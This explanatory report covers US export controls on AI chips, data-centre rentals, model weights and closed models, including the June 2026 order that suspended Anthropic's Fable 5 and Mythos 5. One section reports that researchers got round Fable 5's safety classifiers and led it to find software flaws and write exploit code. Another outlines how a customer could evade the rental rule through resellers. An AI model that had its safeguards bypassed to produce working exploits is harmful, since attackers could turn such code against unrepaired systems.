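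The rule regulates the chips rather than the rental. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to such customers. For chips already in place, BIS relies on the fact that a change of use within a country can legally count as a transfer. A Malaysian operator that starts serving a large Chinese customer therefore needs a licence, even though its chips haven't moved. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale. The *de minimis* rule does not exempt an American chip that a foreign manufacturer has built into a server.

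BIS describes the rule as a control on foreign data centres. A Chinese company can apparently still rent chips in the United States, where they have not been exported, but American investigators can demand the operator's records there.

**What the seller must know.** The seller needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use at the time of the sale. Nvidia may lack that knowledge if it sells to an operator that has no customers yet. If the operator later signs a contract with a Chinese company, the operator must get the licence, and it may be a foreign firm with no staff or property in the United States. But the legal definition of knowledge covers sellers who ignore obvious warning signs, so Nvidia would risk breaking the rules if it sold without a licence to an operator whose only likely customer was Chinese.

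"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, the equivalent of about 760 H100s at about 15,800 TPP each. At $30,000 per chip, they would cost roughly $23 million.

| Chip | TPP | Number of chips that reach 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | about 2,400 |
| H100 or H200 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 330 |

The 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia would total about seven times the threshold if each was as powerful as a B200. The 300 servers in Malaysia would total about three times the threshold if each held eight H100s, but if each held eight A100s, they would total 11.98 million TPP, just below it.

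A customer below the threshold can still train a large model. DeepSeek reported that the main part of training its V3 model took less than two months on 2,048 H800s. With 760 H800s, about the most that the threshold allows, the same work would take about five months. The rule is a greater obstacle to companies that train the largest models, which need many times as much computing power, or that serve large numbers of users. TPP also measures speed rather than total use, so a customer who runs 700 H100s all year stays below 12 million TPP, while one who runs 800 for a week exceeds it.

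BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that a network joins into a single system, sharing resources and balancing work between them. Otherwise, an operator could stay below the threshold by dividing one customer's work among several buildings. A customer could still rent 700 H100s from each of four unconnected operators. This would suit a company answering users' questions with a finished model, because each site could work alone. It would be less suitable for training, because the customer would have to connect the sites, and BIS might then count their computing power together.

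Online shops and social media companies use AI chips to run recommendation systems, which choose the products or videos each person sees. BIS exempted commercial recommendation systems, subject to conditions, because it thinks they do not pose the same threat. The same chips can also train a language model, so an operator who relies on the exemption has to know what the customer is running, but operators often promise customers not to look at this.

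An operator that was already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule starts. If BIS is slow, an operator could apply before the deadline and still miss it. BIS reviews applications case by case, which leaves operators and their customers unsure what to expect. The stated consequence of carrying on without a licence is "future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a cloud company that needs each new generation of chips, but less serious for a company that exists to serve a single customer and already has all the chips it wants.

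In the same document BIS made claims about the legal status of earlier data centres that had served Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions would have a good defence against penalties for past rentals.

### New licences for five countries

BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which it considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Shipments to many other countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, already needed licences. Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia appear in the Megaspeed investigation. The reason for including Brazil is less obvious, since none of the large smuggling cases made public has centred on it.

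Companies headquartered in the United States, and their subsidiaries, are exempt if the exporter files reports, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Malaysia without a licence while its Malaysian competitor must wait for one. The exemption makes sense for enforcement because American courts have power over the exempt companies, but it also gives those companies a commercial advantage in the countries whose help Washington needs. It does not cover remote access, so the American company still needs a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

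The new licences may prove more useful for enforcement than the rules on renting. BIS learns from an application who wants the chips, how many and where, before the chips leave the factory. It can also ask about the operator's expected customers while the operator still needs its approval.

The rule will also make it harder for a Chinese company to order chips through a design firm in Singapore. The foundry rule of January 2025 gave chip factories several ways to show that a customer's processor was not a restricted AI chip. BIS has now removed some of them for designers in countries where advanced chips need a licence, including the five newly added ones.

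### What operators have to find out

A data centre that wants to obey the rule must investigate its customers much as a bank does. It needs to know:

- who the customer is, and whether it is renting on behalf of somebody else;
- who owns or controls it, and where its ultimate parent has its headquarters;
- how much computing power it can use across all linked sites;
- what it is running, if the operator relies on the exemption for recommendation systems.

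Operators must check whether any person in China directly or indirectly controls a customer, but they need a licence only if the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered there, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) explains. A Singapore company owned personally by a Chinese citizen should therefore draw scrutiny from operators, but they might not need a licence to serve it.

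Suppose a Shanghai company wants 900 H100s. It signs a contract with a new reseller in Singapore, which rents the chips from an operator in Malaysia. The rule covers indirect access, so the operator needs a licence if it knows about the Shanghai company. But the operator's contract names the reseller, the money comes from a Singapore bank, and the user may log in through a server in Singapore. The contract between the reseller and the Shanghai company may be the only document that identifies the real customer. A customer who brings the training data in by suitcase, as the engineers in Malaysia did, also avoids a large, noticeable data transfer from China.

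An American investigator checking who uses rented chips would need the reseller's contracts, the operator's usage records and the ownership records of every company in between, all of which are outside the United States. BIS can ask for these records and refuse future licences to anyone who will not cooperate, but it cannot search an office in Singapore. Its officers abroad have mostly checked whether goods were in the right place. A missing chip is evidence of smuggling, but in a rental case every chip may be where the operator said it would be. Checking remote access means reading contracts and computer logs in several languages, and 25 officers could do this for only a small share of the world's data centres.

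Operators have better evidence than BIS, but they also earn the rent. A large cloud company can lose one of its many customers without much harm, but it has much to lose if Nvidia stops supplying it. A small operator that depends on one Chinese customer has a strong reason to accept whatever the reseller tells it.

### How governments and industry responded

The four Southeast Asian governments responded cautiously. Singapore said it did not condone companies using their association with the country to break other countries' laws, and that it was discussing the details with American officials. Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that the country did not want to be "a hub for transshipment" and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it might affect investment. Malaysia had announced three days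 before the rule that its customs officers were checking whether anyone had re-exported chips from the country and, if so, whether this was legal.

These governments want American chips, so they have reason to help, but they may hold back because Chinese demand has helped to pay for their new data centres. Garekar (2026) writes in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the crackdown could end the region's data-centre boom. Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American operator Digital Realty, stressed that the rule was still interim. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment, and Morrison Foerster advised them to concentrate on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. If BIS raises the threshold or narrows the definition of a linked site, much of the current business could continue.

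John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Some criticism concerned how the government had written the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had drafted it, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this had never happened with a BIS rule before. BIS will still have to interpret the rule, process the applications and find violators.

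The five countries' own laws are more useful against smuggling than against renting. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export or tranship advanced American AI chips, so its customs officers can stop a shipment to China under Malaysian law. Singapore has charged people with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers. In Indonesia, officials raided the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request and found empty server racks, according to a Straits Times report cited by Ang. In each case, the authorities could look for missing goods or a false statement.

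Renting a chip in a Malaysian data centre to a Chinese company does not fall under Malaysia's permit system, which applies when a chip leaves the country. Fraud law could apply if the operator told Nvidia that it had no Chinese customers, but only if Nvidia had asked. Police in host countries would need a domestic law against honest rentals before they could investigate one, and their governments have little reason to pass such a law while the business is profitable.

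Washington has therefore threatened governments as well as companies. BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerated evasion and might restrict US imports from them, require more licences for their chips or lower their standing in the export control system. Congress made a similar threat to Western Europe in the Battle Act of 1951. The threat is credible because these countries cannot yet get equally good chips in large numbers elsewhere. But if BIS cut off a whole country, it would also punish operators who had checked their customers and give every buyer there a reason to look for chips that Washington does not control.

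## Open-source software, published models and access to closed ones

The November 2026 rule may stop a company in Shanghai from renting a thousand chips in Malaysia, but the company can still download many trained models and most of the software it would run on those chips. American export rules generally do not cover files that anyone may download. Models that their makers keep on their own servers are easier to withhold. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to try to keep two such models from all foreigners.

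### The exemption for published software

The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* places unclassified software or technology outside the export rules once somebody has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Putting it in a public library or on an open website is enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security says researchers may also send unpublished work to foreign co-authors, reviewers and conference organisers if they intend to make it public.

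The exemption covers the main software tools for building AI. Most developers train their models with free frameworks such as PyTorch, which Meta released and a foundation now runs. A Chinese company on the Entity List can download PyTorch without a licence. Huawei could also keep using the open-source part of Google's Android system after BIS listed the company in 2019, but Google stopped supplying its app store, which is not open source, for new Huawei phones.

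BIS has made exceptions to the exemption for published material. Published encryption code stays under the rules unless it meets certain conditions, and so do some files for making guns. BIS could write a similar exception for model weights, though 1990s court rulings that treated code as speech might limit it. The exception would have to apply before the weights are published, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

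DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, they fit on a portable drive and take about an hour and a half to download over a fast office connection of one gigabit per second. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had put them on a public file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take the copies down but could not delete those that people had already saved. Meta later published newer versions under a licence that forbids military use. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a Llama model for intelligence work. Meta called this unauthorised but could not switch the model off.

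### Development without an exporter

Export law assumes that somebody in one country sends something to somebody in another. In an open-source project, hundreds of people in dozens of countries may add to a single public copy. If a German engineer improves a program that an Indian engineer started, and a Chinese company downloads the result, no government has an obvious exporter to license.

RISC-V, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began in 2010, applies this way of working to chip design. It is an open standard for the basic instructions that a processor carries out, and anyone may design a processor to it without paying or asking permission. Its main rivals belong to companies, which can refuse a customer or may be legally required to. In 2022 the British company Arm reportedly decided that it could not get export licences to sell its most advanced server designs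 to Alibaba.

The organisation that maintains RISC-V moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020, after foreign members worried about American trade policy. Its members include Alibaba and Huawei. In 2023 several members of Congress urged the government to restrict American work on RISC-V that might help China. But a ban would leave China with the published standard, and could remove American engineers from the committees that write the next version. A company that uses the standard still has to design a fast processor and find a factory able to make it, so the standard gives China less than its critics sometimes imply.

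Governments have more power over the people in an open-source project than over its code. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer of the Linux operating system, removed about a dozen people, most of them with Russian email addresses, from the list of maintainers, who decide which changes go into their part of the program. He cited only "various compliance requirements", but another senior developer later explained that the reason was American sanctions on the maintainers' employers. Sanctions law restricts dealings with particular people and companies, so it could apply even though the code was public. Anyone in Russia could still download, change and run Linux.

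### Classification 4E091

BIS has put AI model weights on its control list only once. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created classification 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications). That threshold was roughly double the number of operations used to train the most advanced models of the time, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

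Engineers often estimate the operations needed to train a language model as

6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token (a word or part of one) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3% of the threshold. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 in under two months would have needed about four and a half years to reach 10²⁶.

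BIS considered the amount of computing used to train a model a "reasonable proxy" for its performance, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025). The measure is convenient because a developer can calculate it without testing the model. But training methods improve, so the same number of operations produces a better model each year. DeepSeek's V3 competed with leading American models of its time, though its training used a small fraction of the operations set as the threshold.

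The rule required a licence to send controlled weights to any country. BIS would presume approval for companies based in the 18 partner countries and denial for companies based elsewhere. An exception let companies from the United States and those partners store weights in most of the world if they met security standards. A cloud company that helped train a controlled model for a customer with a parent company outside the United States and the partner countries was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*.

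BIS also wrote a foreign direct product rule for weights. The rule treated a data centre as a factory and the trained model as its product, so a closed model that an Indian company trained in India on Nvidia chips could need an American licence. Gibson Dunn's lawyers thought few advanced closed models would fall outside the rule, but they doubted BIS could enforce it. Foreign developers might not know about it, or might not accept American authority over their models.

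Open-weight models were exempt. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) attributes this to BIS's existing policy on published software and technology. BIS also judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks for the time being. The exemption extended to private versions of open models, unless the developer's further training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the operations used to train the best open model, whichever was higher.

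The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) states that closed models weaker than the best open one were also exempt. If a Chinese company had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, American companies could have exported closed models trained with fewer. The rule thus accounted for foreign availability by raising the threshold automatically, whereas the 1988 trade act required officials to investigate what foreign suppliers could offer. However, the threshold depended on operations, so an equally good open model trained with fewer operations might not have raised it.

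*The Open Weight Paradox* calls the control largely symbolic because of these exemptions. That is fair if the aim was to keep capable models in general from China. But the rule could still have forced a company to secure its best closed weights before storing them in a foreign data centre. A rival that stole those weights would get the results of a very expensive training run.

Nobody can say how well the rule would have worked, because the Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced it and formally removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026. The government kept the power to try again. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the rule, stayed in force.

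### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open-weight models now come mostly from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says open models catch up with closed ones in "only a few months". In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models, open and closed, had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Both figures may understate how far open models lag, because developers can tune a model to do well on public tests and American companies keep some of their strongest models unreleased.

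A ban on publishing American weights would deny Chinese users very little, since they can already download Chinese models that are as good or better. It would also leave users in other countries who want an open model with fewer alternatives to the Chinese ones. A control on the best closed models could deny more, but only for a while, because the lag is several months. In the earlier formula, *r* is close to 100% for work that last year's models could do, but for work that only the newest models can do, it starts much lower and rises within months.

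Even a short delay can be valuable. If a new model finds software flaws that earlier ones missed, a six-month lead gives defenders time to repair many of them. But the control would have to start again with each new model, and it would help only if the developer had not already released that model to everyone.

Neither Washington nor Beijing focuses mainly on stopping the spread of open-weight models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes how Washington supports open-weight models and exports to allies while restricting the supply of chips to China. Beijing promotes open-source AI abroad, especially in poorer countries. According to the paper, chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained.

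### What weights are worth without chips

Running a model takes chips, so chip controls can still limit what a buyer gets from a free one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper unrelated to the LessWrong essay, compares weights to encryption software rather than to uranium centrifuges, and concludes that governments should concentrate on hardware.

How much protection this gives depends on how many people want to use the model. V3's weights need 671 gigabytes of fast memory. A server with eight H200s has about 1,130 gigabytes, enough for the weights and the calculations in progress. It costs a few hundred thousand dollars and can serve many users at once. A shortage of chips is a serious limit for a company that wants to serve hundreds of millions of people, or a government that wants AI agents working throughout its armed forces, because each needs thousands of these servers.

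Chip controls matter much less to a small group planning a cyberattack, which may need only one server, which it could rent. The licensing threshold in the November 2026 rule is about 760 H200s, enough to run some 95 copies of V3. Smaller open models run on a good laptop. The controls therefore limit how widely a rival can use a published model much more than they limit who can use it at all.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* also warns that controls built into chips could be used for censorship. It proposes requiring several governments to agree before anyone can activate the controls, along with public logs and independent audits.

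### The letter of 12 June 2026

The maker of a closed model, unlike the maker of a published one, can cut off a user at any time. On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests likely to help a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners who defend computer systems. Anthropic considered it better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

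On 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of the Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

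Anthropic could legally have kept serving Americans, but the order took effect at once and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It therefore shut off both models for everyone that day. An internet address may reveal which country a user is in, but not their citizenship. One business account may also serve employees of many nationalities, or pass requests to the model automatically. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) to find every internal tool that used the models and check whether it gave foreign staff access to them.

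The government did not publish the letter, and Anthropic complained that it gave no details of the security concern. An official confirmed only that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). According to press reports cited by Mayer Brown, the government acted after an American company told senior officials that its researchers could get round Fable 5's safeguards. Officials feared that users could then make the model find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. A foreign intelligence service with that ability could attack systems before anyone had repaired them. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought this worry had a factual basis, given what was publicly known about the models.

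The researchers worked for Amazon. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes them as obtaining information about how to conduct a cyberattack, whereas Anthropic calls the same results routine defensive work. Both descriptions could be accurate, because defenders also need to know where a flaw is and how to trigger it. According to Anthropic, the technique made Fable 5 identify several flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 and an older, much weaker Anthropic model, and all of them could do it.

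If Anthropic's tests were sound, a licence requirement could not have kept this ability from China. The company had an interest in making the problem look small, but outsiders can repeat the tests on the models it named. The tests do not rule out that a better technique would have unlocked something worse. Officials who had just seen one way round the safeguards had some reason to suspect others, and Anthropic expects people to eventually find more serious ones.

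### Was access an export?

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that particular exports need a licence. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making machines to certain Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the method familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented.

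According to Mayer Brown, the letter gave two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation could support a ban on users in China, but it does not seem to cover a customer in Canada.

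The first ground is broader, but it depends on treating a model as "technology" and access to it as an export. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter named no such item. Treating access as an export also contradicted BIS's opinions on remote computing. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown took the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked that power.

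Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's authority. BIS avoided relying on the legal theory behind the order in its November rule, which regulates chips rather than access to them.

Other objections concerned procedure. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done under a statute with a "transparent, fair, clear" process (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Just Security warned that private, one-off orders leave other companies unsure what the government considers dangerous. It also noted speculation that officials had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could instead publish a temporary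 classification with technical limits that applied to every developer.

### From partial approval to withdrawal

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed unavailable, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This made some sense, because officials could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public. At about the same time, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

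Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable new models, to tell them quickly about serious ways round its safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was available to users worldwide again the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* links the decision to Anthropic's security commitments. Axios said it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the department's concerns, especially about access by foreigners.

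Few export controls have taken effect so quickly. Anthropic complied within hours because it was an American company that could switch off every user's access, which it could not have done with a model whose weights it had published. But if the danger was a flaw in the safeguards, the letter restricted the wrong thing, since an American criminal could have used the same technique. The eventual fix was a better filter for all users. Export law gave the government a fast way to stop the product and bargain over its safeguards, though Congress had not clearly designed it for that purpose.

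### Training on a rival's answers

A rival can also learn from a closed model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions, saves the answers, and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. The most useful answers show careful reasoning or a long task completed step by step, which human experts would charge a lot to write. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against its terms of service.

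OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. DeepSeek's researchers later wrote that the web pages used to train V3 contained answers from OpenAI's models, but that they had not included the answers deliberately. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, which it does not sell in China. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might have in a few weeks, so individual accounts would have been hard to spot.

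If each of those answers contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. Distillation on this scale could improve a model's reasoning or coding near the end of its training, but it could not replace the main training run or the chips for it. How much of China's progress is due to distillation is uncertain, because the accusations come from competitors and outsiders cannot examine the account records.

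Export law is badly suited to stopping distillation, in which a rival trains a new model on a closed model's answers. An answer that explains how to fix a spreadsheet is not controlled technology, and any harm comes from collecting millions of such answers. The American laboratory would also be the exporter. BIS can impose civil penalties even on exporters who did not know they were breaking the rules, so a laboratory deceived by thousands of false accounts might be penalized. If the rival then publishes the new model's weights, they fall under the exemption for published technology.

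Fraud and contract law fit the conduct better, since the customer lied about who it was. But as with smugglers, the people responsible may be in China, where an American court cannot easily reach them. The laboratories can do more by checking the identity of heavy users, looking for accounts that ask similar questions in bulk, and sharing what they find with each other. BIS could put an offending company on the Entity List, but that would cut off its access to American models only if answering a question counted as an export. Under the theory behind the June letter it would, and so would answering questions from the millions of foreigners who use American models for ordinary work.
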